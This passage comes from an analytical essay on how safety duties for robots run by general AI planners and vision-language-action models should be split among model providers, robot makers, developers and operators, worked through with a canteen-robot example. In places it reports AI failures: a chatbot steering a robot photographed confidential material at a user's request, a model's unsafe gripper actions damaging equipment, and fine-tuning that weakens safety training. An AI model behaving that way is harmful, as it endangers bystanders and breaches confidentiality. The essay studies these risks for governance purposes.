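The integrator then checks the result on the real installation. It measures how long the arm takes to stop, tests the scanner's zones, and measures contact forces if it relies on them. Finally, it writes the factory a handbook covering the intended use, emergencies, maintenance and any remote intervention. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* advises factories to read the standard's section on this information, because it lists everything the integrator should hand over.

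The integrator can follow the procedure without understanding how the AI model works. They can assume that the model may command any movement the hardware permits, at the worst possible moment, and choose scanners, speed limits and barriers that keep people safe anyway. This is the main reason defenders of the view think it can still hold for robots built on general models.

But Part 2 is less useful for monitoring. Its main clauses cover the work from the risk assessment to the handbook, which suits an installation that changes little after the integrator leaves. A robot whose planner changes twice a year needs someone to keep checking it.

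### Robots that the standards do not yet fit

Part 2 does not cover the canteen robot. Its published scope excludes service robots, consumer products, places open to the public and the hazards of a mobile platform's movement (ISO, 2025). A wheeled robot that clears tables for diners is a service robot, which comes under a different standard, ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. The comment stage for a draft revision ended in November 2024 (ISO, 2024), but the catalogue lists the revision as unpublished.

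Cutting the power is the usual last resort in industrial safety, but it can make a factory humanoid fall on someone. Existing standards do not help, according to the proposal for a new one held by BSI, the British standards body. ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, so its requirements could change. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. The draft covers only the robot itself, and only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integration.

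A developer who puts a general model on a walking humanoid has no dedicated standard for the duties this view assigns to it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that the adaptation of safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards.

A defender can reply that the missing standard should be written, rather than the job given to somebody else. That is partly right. The general method in ISO 12100 works for any machine, and a competent engineer could apply it to a canteen. But a small company would have to make many decisions itself for which a factory integrator can rely on the 223 pages of Part 2.

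### What providers put in their terms

Providers already treat the developer as responsible in their terms. Google tells developers in its guide to the planner, *Gemini Robotics ER*, that it is their responsibility "to maintain a safe environment around the robot". Google DeepMind warns on its safety page that it has not tested its models on every robot, and makes the customer responsible for using the models and any equipment safely.

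Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), the developer accepts that the robotics models may act unpredictably, that Google does not warrant their safety on the developer's hardware, and that operating any robot is "completely at your own risk". For agentic services, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself, the terms make the developer solely responsible for what the service does and for supervising it in production. This clause probably applies to the planner, because Google's developer guide describes it as agentic.

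Another condition is that the developer may not let identifiable people near the robot until they have been told that Google may receive their images and voices, and have agreed to it. In the canteen, this applies to everyone who eats there on any day, including visitors.

The chip company NVIDIA publishes its GR00T family of VLAs with open weights. *Explainability*, NVIDIA's data sheet for version N1.6, states that the company has not tested the model for "mission critical applications that require functional safety" and does not intend it for them. Functional safety is safety that depends on a control system working correctly, for example when a scanner has to stop an arm. NVIDIA does not forbid such uses, but leaves the user to add the necessary safeguards and bear the risk.

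NVIDIA (2026) nevertheless advertised the next version, N1.7, as "factory-floor ready". Both statements can be true if the model only moves the goods and separate certified devices protect the workers. A buyer who read only the advertisement could easily miss that condition.

NVIDIA is also cautious about models that it has adapted itself. For *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), the company fine-tuned N1.7 on 402 demonstrations of a single task, picking up an apple and putting it down, on a single humanoid, the Unitree G1. It evaluated the result on the real robot, but still tells customers that they need to test again with data from their own use, first on the separate parts and then on the whole system. A provider that will not vouch for a model adapted to one task on one robot is unlikely to vouch for one used in a setting as varied as a canteen.

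Physical Intelligence imposes fewer conditions. It developed its first open model, π0, for its own robots, and its *openpi* calls the release an experiment that "may or may not work for you". The next model, π0.5, has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Qualcomm's *Pi0.5*. This open-source licence offers no warranty and does not restrict what people use the software for. A developer could put π0.5 in the canteen without breaking any promise to Physical Intelligence.

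Companies further down the chain also pass the responsibility on. A small developer called robocurve fine-tuned N1.7 for a particular pair of robot arms and published the result. The notes to robocurve's *GR00T N1.7* make users responsible for safe integration and rule out use near people without a hardware emergency stop and enforced limits on the arms' reach and force. They report how closely the model's predicted movements matched a set of recorded ones, but give no success rates from a real robot or a simulation. Anyone who builds on this version gets a model that NVIDIA has not tested on the new task and that robocurve has tested only against recordings.

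These terms are weak evidence about who ought to carry the duties, because the providers that wrote them benefit from passing the duties on. They are better evidence of gaps in the providers' own testing. Someone has to test the combination of model and machine that customers will use, and the developer is usually the first company to have it.

### Whether Google's ban covers the canteen

Google prohibits developers from using the robotics models for "safety-critical applications or work", a condition that seems to undermine the whole arrangement. Its examples are healthcare, transportation, and any other setting that relies heavily on safety rules, where a malfunction "could reasonably foreseeably lead to" death, injury or property damage. Google DeepMind repeats the restriction in the model card for ER 2.

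Read literally, this covers most robots that work near people. A malfunctioning canteen robot could foreseeably scald somebody, and even one that handled only empty plates could damage property. The developer would then have a duty to ensure the safety of a robot it had no permission to build. After an accident, Google could say that the developer should not have used the model in that robot.

A narrower reading is that the model must not do the safety-critical part of the work. The developer could let the planner choose which table to clear, as long as a certified scanner stops the robot when someone steps in front of it. This reading fits the rest of the contract better. Google asks developers to "use discretion" before using the models in commercial or public environments, which would be odd advice if it had banned nearly all such uses. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI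 Preview Products* also allow customers to use ER 2 commercially, although they may use most of Google's preview products only for evaluation and testing.

Google probably intends the narrower reading, but that does not fully resolve the problem with the canteen robot, because the scanner does not help with the knife under the napkin. If the robot depends on the learned models to handle that knife safely, its use of them is arguably safety-critical on either reading.

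Google could settle much of this by listing the protective functions that a developer must provide independently of the model. Until it does, a small developer has to guess which reading Google would adopt after an injury.

### A model that the developer cannot inspect

The other main objection is that the duty falls on a company that cannot inspect the most important component. The canteen developer has no access to the hosted planner's weights or training data. Downloading an open model would help less than one might expect, because nobody can predict how the robot will handle a steak knife by reading the model's three billion parameters.

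The available documents do not make up for this. Google DeepMind lists no specific limitations in the model card for ER 2 and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general-purpose model ER 2 is based on. In the developer guide, Google warns that the planner can give false information about ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs, and that complex requests can take longer. Both warnings are useful, but a developer cannot learn from them how often the planner overlooks cutlery.

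Defenders of the developer's duty point out that integrators have always used components they could not inspect, such as motor controllers whose source code they do not read. But the maker of a safety-rated controller states how often it may fail, and the integrator can use that figure in its calculations. The provider of a general model supplies no such figure, so the developer must either measure the model's failure rate or design the robot so that its safety does not depend on that rate.

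Measuring a robot's failure rate is practical only for fairly common failures. If a robot completes a number of independent trials without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below three divided by that number. The canteen developer would need about 3,000 faultless trials to show that its robot mishandles a knife less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 30 seconds each, these would take 25 hours, which a small company could manage. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million faultless trials, or nearly three years of continuous testing. If Google replaced the planner halfway through, the earlier trials might no longer count.

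The developer has the most freedom in design. It can ask diners to return their own knives and hot drinks, and let the robot collect only plates and empty cups. It can run the robot behind a barrier, or after lunch. Each restriction removes a hazard without anyone having to understand the model. The first step of a risk assessment, setting the limits of the application, is partly meant to encourage such choices. A developer that finds the remaining risk too high can decline to sell the robot, as the duty should lead it to do.

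The restrictions also make the robot less useful to the customer. A catering firm that wants tables cleared may not pay much for a robot that leaves the knives and mugs behind. A competitor with lower standards might offer a robot that collects everything, and the buyer would struggle to tell that it was less safe until somebody was hurt.

A developer also cannot design around faults it does not know about. If an updated planner begins to mistake steak knives for spoons, the developer may discover this in its tests and stop the robot from handling knives. But the developer cannot correct the planner, and it cannot know whether another developer, with a similar robot in a hospital kitchen, noticed the same mistake a month earlier.

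## The case for placing more of the duties on the model provider

People who want the model provider to carry more of the duties argue that some faults arise in the model, and that the provider is best able to find and repair them but has little obligation to do either. For example, a planner that mistakes steak knives for spoons makes the same mistake in every robot that uses it, and only the provider can retrain it. Supporters of this view accept that somebody still has to visit the site where a robot will work and check details such as the gaps between canteen tables.

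### Faults that arise in the model

A general robotics model may misread a scene. It may also obey a dangerous request, such as when a diner jokingly tells the robot to throw a mug to a colleague. Or it may act when it is unsure, for example by grabbing a napkin without checking what is underneath. These faults can appear in any building, so a provider can look for them without knowing where the robot will work. Researchers have begun to write tests for them. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) examines how vision-language-action models respond when an instruction conflicts with the facts, and cites other new benchmarks on recognising hazards and declining to act.

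*Open questions in physical AI safety*, an essay that surveys the field, argues that current work "guards the wrong layer". It distinguishes action safety, which means not hitting things or pressing too hard, from decision safety, which means choosing an action that is right in the circumstances. A robot that gently sets a soft toy on a hot stove has moved safely but made a dangerous decision. The essay says that existing methods handle collisions but leave the model's decisions "entirely unguarded". That is too strong, because Google tests whether its planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when unsure, according to Parada. But no law requires Google to run those particular tests or to show developers the results.

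The safety training that chatbots receive does not fill the gap. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, says chatbot guardrails are "designed for pixels, not physics". *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper by the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new American non-profit, describes a common way of building VLAs that helps to explain the problem. A provider starts with a model that can already interpret images and text, and reassigns the least-used entries in its vocabulary to stand for movements. It then trains the model on recordings of people steering robots, so that the model learns to produce the same movements when given the same images and instruction. Those recordings presumably show people doing what the instruction asks, so the model sees few examples of refusal.

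The white paper also cites an experiment in which Sharrock and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot model, steer a robot. When a user asked, Claude photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and gave the user the pictures. One experiment cannot establish how common such lapses are. But developers who build on a model like this can block only the requests they think of, because they have no access to the training that led the model to comply with the others.

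The provider's other advantage is that it can detect and correct faults across many robots. Suppose a planner mistakes a knife for a spoon once in every 100,000 items. A canteen robot that lifts 1,000 items a day would make the mistake about every 100 days, and its developer might well dismiss it as chance. Across 500 such robots, the mistake would happen five times a day. A provider that received the reports could recognise the pattern, retrain the model and update all 500 robots. Until then, every robot would have the same fault, and *Open questions* points out that robots running identical models can fail in the same way at the same moment.

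*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that engineers have to design safety into a general-purpose robot from the beginning and keep working on it while the robot is in use. The canteen robot's design began at the model provider, long before the developer bought the arms.

### Which failures buyers will correct

The Physical AI Safety Institute says published success rates for robot models are typically 80–90% on benchmarks. It expects homes and workplaces to be harder than benchmarks, so it estimates a failure rate of 20% or more in real use. Some failures would only be inconvenient, such as a robot freezing, but others would break things or hurt people. The institute argues that households will not buy robots this unreliable, so companies must fix these failures to sell their robots. It therefore leaves these failures out of its case for safety research.

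The institute worries about a model that does very well in evaluation and then causes harm in a situation nobody tried. A buyer cannot detect this in a demonstration, and the robot may work well for months before it happens. The institute doubts that companies will deal with such failures unprompted, since chatbot providers have failed to prevent many real-world harms. Buyers might demand more of a machine in their kitchen, but that is harder when the software changes after sale and liability is unclear.

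Tests in simulation support the idea that a robot can perform well and still be dangerous. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes software that records each simulated run and applies the rules that make sense for the task. These rules cover the surroundings, the objects the robot handles and the robot itself. Each rule produces a score, which is negative if the robot broke the rule, and a run counts as safe only if no score is negative.

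*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of runs. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. A buyer who counted only finished tasks would miss these problems. However, breaking a rule does not necessarily injure someone, and the simulated scenes contained no people.

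The institute may be too hopeful about the failures that buyers do notice. 1X has been taking orders for its home robot, NEO, although the robot still needs help from a remote worker. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab called Convergent Robotics, add that employers have introduced technologies that severely harmed many workers before regulation caught up. They also cite IS-Bench, a benchmark on which a model became safer but substantially less capable when it had to reason about safety first. If that trade-off is common, a provider that improves safety could lose customers to one that does not.

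### The claim about spending

According to the white paper, companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build robot models, while dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero". The two claims rest on very different evidence.

The institute reached the first figure by adding up the money companies had raised by mid-2026. About $7.9 billion went to companies that mainly build models, and $10.8 billion to those that mainly build humanoids. The totals appear to go back to each company's founding. Physical Intelligence's $1.07 billion, for example, is too large to be one year's money, so it probably includes the $70 million in seed financing and the later $400 million round that The Robot Report covered.

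The $18.7 billion is therefore several years' fundraising, not annual spending on capability. Much of the humanoid makers' share presumably pays for factories, motors and hands. The table lists one of them, NEURA Robotics, with NVIDIA's model rather than its own. World Labs, listed among the model builders, treats robotics as one of several uses for its technology. But the total excludes whatever Google and NVIDIA spend on robot models from their own revenue.

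The figure of zero has weaker support. The institute gives no count of safety spending and qualifies the statement with "to our knowledge". "Dedicated funding" could also leave out safety staff employed by the providers. In a call for workshop papers, Häon (2026), one of the institute's founders, writes that almost nobody is working on the safety of these models, but the same call lists a speaker, Vikas Sindhwani, as a robot safety and alignment lead. Parada credits him as a member of the Gemini Robotics team. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) calls Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark the most empirically rigorous evaluation of physical safety in foundation models, the broad class that includes general robotics models.

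It is safer to say that investors have put billions into robot models and robots, and that there seems to be no public figure for what the companies spend on safety. The gap between the two is probably still very wide. The institute is asking for donations to help close it, so it has an interest in making the field look neglected.

The white paper and the essay by Alt and colleagues mainly call for research, and neither sets out a legal duty for providers. Even if providers spend too little on safety, lawmakers could respond by funding universities or putting more pressure on developers instead. The argument for a duty on providers depends more on their knowledge and reach than on their budgets.

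### What providers could be made to do

A law that only told providers to make their models safe would be impossible to check, so it would need to set more specific duties. It could, for example, require providers to run a minimum set of tests before release and publish the results, including the failures. For a planner, the tests could cover misread scenes, dangerous requests, impossible tasks and whether it asks for help. For a VLA, they could include rule-based simulations on several kinds of robot.

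Passing SafeVLA-Bench in its present form would be little evidence of safety in the canteen, because judging closeness to people, burns and spilled liquids would need extra measurements and new rules. Some testing also requires real hardware. *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions a team that let a leading general AI model steer a robot's gripper directly, and stopped the physical trials after the model's unsafe actions damaged equipment. It would be better for a provider to discover such behaviour than for a customer to.

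Providers could also be required to publish their models' limits on each type of robot. Google DeepMind does part of this for its on-robot VLA. With the largest amount of training data tested, the model succeeded in 75.6% of attempts on a Dexmate robot but 53.3% on an SO101. Google DeepMind also says the model is weak on tasks unlike those in its training and on robots with many joints. It tracked collision rates in safety tests on particular robots but does not give them in the model card. A canteen developer choosing a pair of arms would want those figures, but Article 53 of the AI Act, where it applies, lets the provider share its test results only with the authorities.

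A third duty could be to notify developers of changes. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* (2026) gives the month of the planner's latest update, but a developer cannot learn from a date whether the planner now handles cutlery differently. The law could require the provider to keep both versions available for a minimum notice period and to give developers the results of the same tests on each. The month that Google allowed in the summer of 2026 was long enough to repeat 3,000 knife trials, but it left little time to redesign the robot if the new planner failed them.

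Finally, a provider could be required to vet customers before supplying a model. It would ask which robot the customer plans to use, what the robot will handle and who will be nearby. It could then refuse the request or attach conditions.

### How Google chooses its customers

Google already selects customers for some of its models. Any developer who accepts the terms can use the planner, ER 2, and Google DeepMind requires no particular hardware or software. Developers have to apply for the VLAs, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* invites them to "share a few details" and join a waitlist. Access to the previous generation was split the same way. Halfacree, a technology journalist, reported in *Google Aims at Intelligent Robotics* that the planner was public and the VLA was only for "select partners".

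In June 2025, Google DeepMind released its first vision-language-action (VLA) model that runs on the robot itself to a group of trusted testers. The company said it wanted to understand how people used the model and how safe it was, and to gather feedback. The *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, published with the release, lists misuse as a risk, including new ways of tricking robot models into bypassing their safety features.

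Google's practice is good evidence that a provider can turn customers away, but weaker evidence that it can screen uses. The waitlist invitation does not give Google's grounds for refusing an applicant. A tester accepted for stockroom work could later use the same robot in a canteen, unless the contract forbids it and somebody checks. Google may also keep the group of testers small for commercial reasons, since its engineers can support only so many partners.

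Leaving the planner, ER 2, open also makes Google's restrictions on its VLAs less effective. ER 2 can direct any VLA, as Hansen and Xu explain, so a developer denied Google's VLAs could pair ER 2 with OpenVLA and build the robot anyway. The planner decides whether the robot should pick up a knife at all, so many dangerous decisions would arise in the open model.

Google could answer that text harms nobody until a developer connects it to a machine, and that its standard terms prohibit safety-critical work. But that prohibition works only if customers read it, interpret it as Google does and obey it. Google could also ask planner customers the questions it asks VLA applicants, though it would have many more answers to read.

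### Uses that the provider cannot foresee

Robot standards treat safety as a property only of particular applications. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a newsletter commentary, contrasts this with how providers promote their models, whose main selling point is that they are not tied to any one robot or job. On this view, even if a provider tested its model thoroughly, the tests would not show that a particular application was safe.

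The objection has some experimental support. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) used 4,000 matched simulated trials to compare the effects of slowing a robot model's responses and changing the camera's viewpoint. The delay did almost no harm when the camera had the same view as in training, but it became a major source of unsafe behaviour once the view changed. A provider that tested delay alone could easily have missed this. In the canteen, the developer determines both conditions, because it chooses the on-board computer and mounts the camera. The evidence is preliminary, since it comes from one model and one set of tasks, with artificial delays.

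A supporter of provider duties can reply that the maker of a motor does not know every machine it will go into, but still states the loads and temperatures the motor can withstand. A model provider could likewise state the delays and camera positions it had tested, so developers would know when they were outside that range. This would work for a few important conditions, but the provider could not test every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with three settings each make 59,049 combinations, so the developer would still have to test the robot it had built.

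Some of the people most worried about models' decisions also want protection outside the model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) calls for separate layers that monitor a robot and intervene. *Open questions* looks for a check that the model cannot bypass, and points out that a knife is unremarkable near an adult but an emergency near a toddler. Provider duties therefore make most sense when added to the developer's duties. The provider can test whether the planner recognises a knife, and the developer can find out whether the canteen where the robot works is open to families, who may bring toddlers.

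### Models that leave the provider's hands

A provider cannot screen the users of an open-weight model or repair their copies. Even a closed model is harder to protect once it runs on the robot, and the Physical AI Safety Institute expects this on-board computing to make models more vulnerable to hacking and other misuse.

Fine-tuning can also undo the provider's work. The institute cites Qi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that fine-tuning a language model can weaken its safety training even when the customer does not intend it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, predicts that keeping models aligned through fine-tuning will become "a defining challenge". If all 200 of the canteen developer's demonstrations end with the robot picking something up, the robot may learn to pick things up when it should stop to ask. It would be unfair to blame the provider for that version without looking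 at what the developer changed.

But most of the proposed duties apply before release, when the provider still controls the model. It can test the model and publish its limits. It can fine-tune the model on a few small sets of ordinary demonstrations, as a customer would, and see whether the safe behaviour survives. Because it cannot recall the weights after release, it has more reason to run this check than the provider of a hosted model. It could also release the model in stages, first to selected testers and then, if their trials go well, to everyone.

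This reply works better for a company like NVIDIA than for a university group with no money for a test programme. A law could exempt non-commercial releases, as the Product Liability Directive does. But a developer could then legally build a canteen robot on a model that nobody had tested for safety.

### Whether small customers would lose access

A provider that is responsible for its customers' robots may accept fewer customers. It would probably keep large companies with their own safety engineers, such as the robot makers that already receive Google's newest VLA. The canteen developer might then have to use an open model with weaker safeguards, and the diners could be worse off.

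Whether a duty gives a provider a reason to sell to more developers depends on the kind of duty. Testing a model, publishing its limits and announcing changes cost about the same however many customers the provider has. If the work costs €3 million, that is €1 million per customer for a provider with three customers and €1,000 for one with 3,000, so these duties give a provider a reason to sell more widely. Screening is different because each new customer adds to the work. The provider's existing exposure to injury claims also grows with each new robot.

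Lawmakers could therefore rely mainly on tests, published limits and notice, and reserve individual screening for riskier uses, such as robots that handle blades or hot liquids among the public. The canteen developer would still have to fill in the form, but a developer whose robot folds towels in a closed laundry would not. The fixed costs would burden small providers most. Google could easily absorb €3 million, but a start-up might decide not to release its model.

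## The case for dividing the duties by who controls what

The arguments for the developer and for the model provider can both be right, because they concern different decisions. Only the provider can retrain a planner that mistakes knives for spoons, but finding out how close together the tables are requires a visit to the canteen. A third position therefore gives each party the duties that go with the decisions it controls. Its supporters also want a record linking each outcome to the model version, the robot and the configuration (the settings and layout the developer chose).

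In the canteen, the provider decides how to train the planner and when to replace it. The robot maker decides how hard the arms can push and how quickly they brake. The developer chooses where the camera goes and what the robot may pick up, and the catering firm decides when the robot runs and who is in the room.

### Responsibility that follows control

Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that "responsibility must follow control". Liu, who directs embodied AI at a research institute in Shenzhen, worries that governments are too slow to see where companies use robots and what happens as a result. A model or cloud company may determine what robots can do at thousands of sites run by other companies, where the injuries and job losses occur. Liu concludes that the companies running the sites cannot be the only ones accountable.

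Liu would give each company duties in proportion to the decisions it makes, rather than make every company liable for everything. These would include duties to disclose information and to notify others of incidents. To apply this rule, investigators must be able to trace an accident back to a decision, so Liu asks for records that connect the model version, the components, the integrator's configuration and the outcome. He compares them to software bills of materials, which list every component in a program.

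Suppose 12 robots in different buildings mistake a steak knife for a spoon in the same week. If all 12 use the same version of the planner but have different arms and cameras, the planner is the likely cause. If they use different planners but the same camera bracket, the bracket is more likely to be the cause. Without a record of each robot's planner and hardware, the incidents look like 12 unrelated accidents. The record has to give the exact version of the planner, which is harder when the planner is hosted and can change overnight.

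Liu gives the example of a warehouse company that uses mobile robots at several sites. The company would record how many robots it has, how long they run, which tasks they affect, how many hours people still spend on those tasks, any safety incidents, and how much of the work depends on a single platform or integrator. The authorities would begin a review if the robots' hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%, or if one platform controlled more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. Liu stresses that these thresholds are illustrative and that nobody has validated them.

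Both triggers concern jobs and market power. The warehouse would report its accidents, but a company whose robots injured someone every month could stay below both thresholds. A similar trigger for safety could, for example, start a review after three reports of the same dangerous mistake within a month. If 500 canteen robots together made the same mistake five times a day, they would reach that threshold on the first day, but only if somebody pooled their reports.

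Liu would scale reporting requirements to the size and risk of the deployment, to spare small experiments. That makes sense for labour statistics, since one canteen hardly affects employment. But for safety, a small developer's report might be the first sign of a fault in a planner that thousands of robots use, so small developers should still have to report serious incidents.

### What the contracts should settle

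Companies can also divide the duties among themselves. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI*, a post on overseeing AI throughout its life, calls on them to do so before a robot goes into use. It lists six matters for their agreements. In the canteen, these might be:

- testing access: whether the developer can try a new planner before it replaces the old one, with enough requests for 3,000 knife trials
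- technical documentation: which cameras, delays and objects the provider has tested
- evidence retention: who keeps the camera images, for how long, and how they protect the diners' privacy
- update notices: how early the provider must announce a change, and in how much detail
- incident cooperation: whether the provider will run the images from an accident through the planner again, which means keeping the old version
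- authority to suspend operation: who may order the robot out of use, and who may allow it back

The post also describes a more detailed record than Liu's. This record may need to include sensor readings, the model and controller versions, the action the model proposed, any safety layer's decision, the motor command, any human intervention and the robot's response. It should also include near misses, because they can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt.

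Those details would help show which company's part failed. If the planner's text labels the object a spoon but the image shows a knife, the planner misread the scene. If the planner's instruction is to leave the knife alone and the gripper closes on it anyway, the fault probably lies in the VLA, which the provider trained and the developer fine-tuned. If the VLA outputs a command for a slow movement and the arm swings fast, the investigator should look at the robot maker's controller.

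A contract can settle these matters only if both companies are willing to negotiate, but the canteen developer has to accept Google's standard terms. Article 25 of the AI Act, which requires written agreements from some suppliers, does not cover machinery. For small developers, lawmakers would probably have to write a minimum set of clauses.

### Singapore's framework and an earlier model

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published one of the more detailed official guides to dividing responsibility for agentic AI, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government launched it in January, and the current version dates from May, with small changes in June. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, presents it as guidance for organisations.

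IMDA describes a chain of model developers, platform providers, tool suppliers, application developers, deployers and end users, but does not set out what each owes the others. Nearly all of its advice is for the deployer, which remains accountable for what its agents do. It advises the deployer to use its contracts to clarify who has which obligations and, if gaps remain, to reconsider whether it can accept the risk. When a supplier's agent is hard to observe, for example because it keeps no log of its actions, the deployer should consider another product or a narrower use.

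The framework does not clearly cover robots. IMDA defines agentic AI as "software systems", though it says an agent's tools may include those for "controlling devices". A planner that calls a robot's functions fits that description. But the framework's chain of responsible parties does not include a robot maker, and the risks it lists are wrong actions, unauthorised actions, bias, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says these risks are likely to be particularly relevant to organisations with sensitive data, such as banks and healthcare providers. A catering firm could learn from the framework how to question its suppliers, but the framework gives no guidance on physical hazards such as a robot's braking distance or the hot tea it carries.

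*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* set out an earlier division of duties in 2023. It comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, and is mainly for model providers. It recommends that providers of narrow models with open weights tell developers about a model's limits, monitor public feedback and notify partners of significant incidents. Application developers still have to assess their own uses. The guidance acknowledges that a provider cannot shut down what others build on open weights.

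### How the car industry handles parts with unknown uses

Car companies have long had to coordinate safety work between suppliers that understand a part and manufacturers that know where it will go. ISO 26262, their standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, has a method for this, described in a clause of Part 10 (ISO, 2012). The standard calls a part that a supplier designs without a particular vehicle in mind a "safety element out of context". Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* explains that component makers often did not know exactly how carmakers would use their parts or what they would connect them to. Many were highly critical of the method at first, but most have since adapted to it.

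The supplier begins by assuming a use for its product. A chip maker, for example, might assume that its chip will help control power steering. It works out what could go wrong in that use, sets safety requirements, designs and tests the chip to meet them, and then records the assumptions behind that work. *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), from the testing and certification company Intertek, divides these assumptions into two groups. Assumptions of use concern what the rest of the system must do, such as react within a set time. Assumptions of environment concern such things as connections, electrical characteristics and communication protocols.

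All this goes into a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from the industry association ZVEI defines the manual as a description of the constraints on using a part and the work needed to integrate it.

Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker's safety manual, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption of use. The introduction says integrators must also comply with the fault checks Microchip has selected. An outside certificate for the part can help, but integrators must still analyse the part in the product they are building, according to Design & Reuse's *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification*.

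The provider of a VLA could do much the same. It might assume a slow, two-armed robot clearing tableware indoors, and test the model for that use. In the manual, it could require that commands reach the arms within 150 milliseconds, that the camera sit within 5 centimetres of a given position, and that a separate certified device stop the arms when someone comes close.

The canteen developer measures a delay of 90 milliseconds and installs the laser scanner. But before the robot is used around diners, the developer discovers that a tray rail forces it to mount the camera 12 centimetres too low. It can move the rail, ask the provider to test the lower position, or run its own trials and record why they are sufficient.

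The comparison with cars has limits. A chip maker that follows the method claims that its part meets stated safety requirements as long as the assumptions hold. Google and NVIDIA make no such claim for their robot models. If providers listed assumptions without making such a claim, the developer would have more to check but no more reason to rely on the model.

Some assumptions are also much easier to check than others. A developer can measure a delay, but may not know whether a canteen's bone-handled knives count as "ordinary tableware". The developer may also have to check the whole list of assumptions again when a hosted planner is updated, whereas a chip's design normally stays the same after sale.

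### The duties in the canteen

The table shows how a supporter of this position might divide the work for the canteen robot. It does not describe current law.

| | Model provider | Robot maker | Application developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Tests for misread objects and dangerous requests; publishes results and assumptions | Measures braking, grip and force; states what happens when power fails | Checks every assumption; tries the finished robot with knives, mugs and people | Checks that the room and the work match the handbook |
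| Monitor | Looks for the same mistake in reports from many customers | Tracks faults in brakes, joints and controllers | Reviews logs, complaints and near misses | Has trained staff watch the robot and note spills and near misses |
| Stop | Withdraws a faulty version, with warning so that robots can stop safely | Builds the emergency stop and a gripper that holds its load | Programs a safe state; can suspend all its robots | Presses the button; takes the robot out of use |
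| Report | Warns every developer that uses the faulty version | Warns customers about faulty hardware | Tells the authorities and the supplier concerned | Tells the developer; preserves the evidence |
| Update | Gives notice and test results; keeps the old version available for a time | Explains how new controller software changes movement | Repeats the trials and decides whether to accept the change | Reports changes to the room, cutlery or working hours |

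The duties in the provider's column fit the hosted planner best. If the provider finds a fault in the onboard VLA, it may have to ask the developer to stop the robots. If the developer had chosen an open model such as OpenVLA, its own column would also include searching for known faults.

Dividing duties by control gives a provider an incentive to give up some control, for instance by refusing to receive accident reports, so that it has fewer duties. A law could treat that refusal as a decision the provider is responsible for. Releasing open weights is also a decision, which supports asking the provider for more testing before release.

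### Gaps between the parties

Suppose the robot carries a steak knife past a diner and cuts her hand. The provider points out that the camera was not in the position the provider had tested. The robot maker shows that the arm moved exactly as the VLA commanded. The developer blames the latest planner, and the catering firm says its staff followed the handbook. All four could be telling the truth.

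Critics of shared duties fear that such cases will be common, because each company will look after only its own part and nobody will look after how the parts work together. The car industry's experience lends them some support. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), a paper from the automotive engineering society SAE, lists dividing safety work along the supply chain among the challenges of applying ISO 26262. In IQPC's *Conference Day 1*, a programme for chip engineers, Martin Oberkönig compares the integrator's task to a jigsaw puzzle. The integrator has to work out what each part takes care of, which of its assumptions another part already satisfies, and what remains to be done. He adds that the scope of a part is sometimes left vague for flexibility.

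Misunderstandings can also surface late. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes designers who think they have covered an assumption, then realise when the design is almost complete that they misinterpreted it. These are practitioners' accounts and do not show how often the method fails or how many accidents it prevents. But a small developer reading a provider's standard terms is likely to miss more than the companies involved, which employ safety engineers and deal with each other directly.

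In an office-software example from IMDA's framework, the drug company MSD uses AI agents from several vendors. Each vendor may have tested its agents within its own platform but not on tasks that cross into another vendor's, so MSD confines the agents to their own platforms by default. The canteen developer cannot do the same, because its robot works only when the planner, the VLA and the arms operate together. But it could limit itself to a combination that somebody has tested as a whole.

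Even two careful companies can overlook a weakness that their parts share. Stanford Law School describes a robot with a separate safety layer that checks each movement before the robot makes it. If a pallet blocks the camera that both the model and the safety layer rely on, the safety layer may approve the model's mistake. In the canteen, a stack of trays could block the camera in the same way. This could happen even if the model had passed the provider's tests and the safety layer had passed the developer's.

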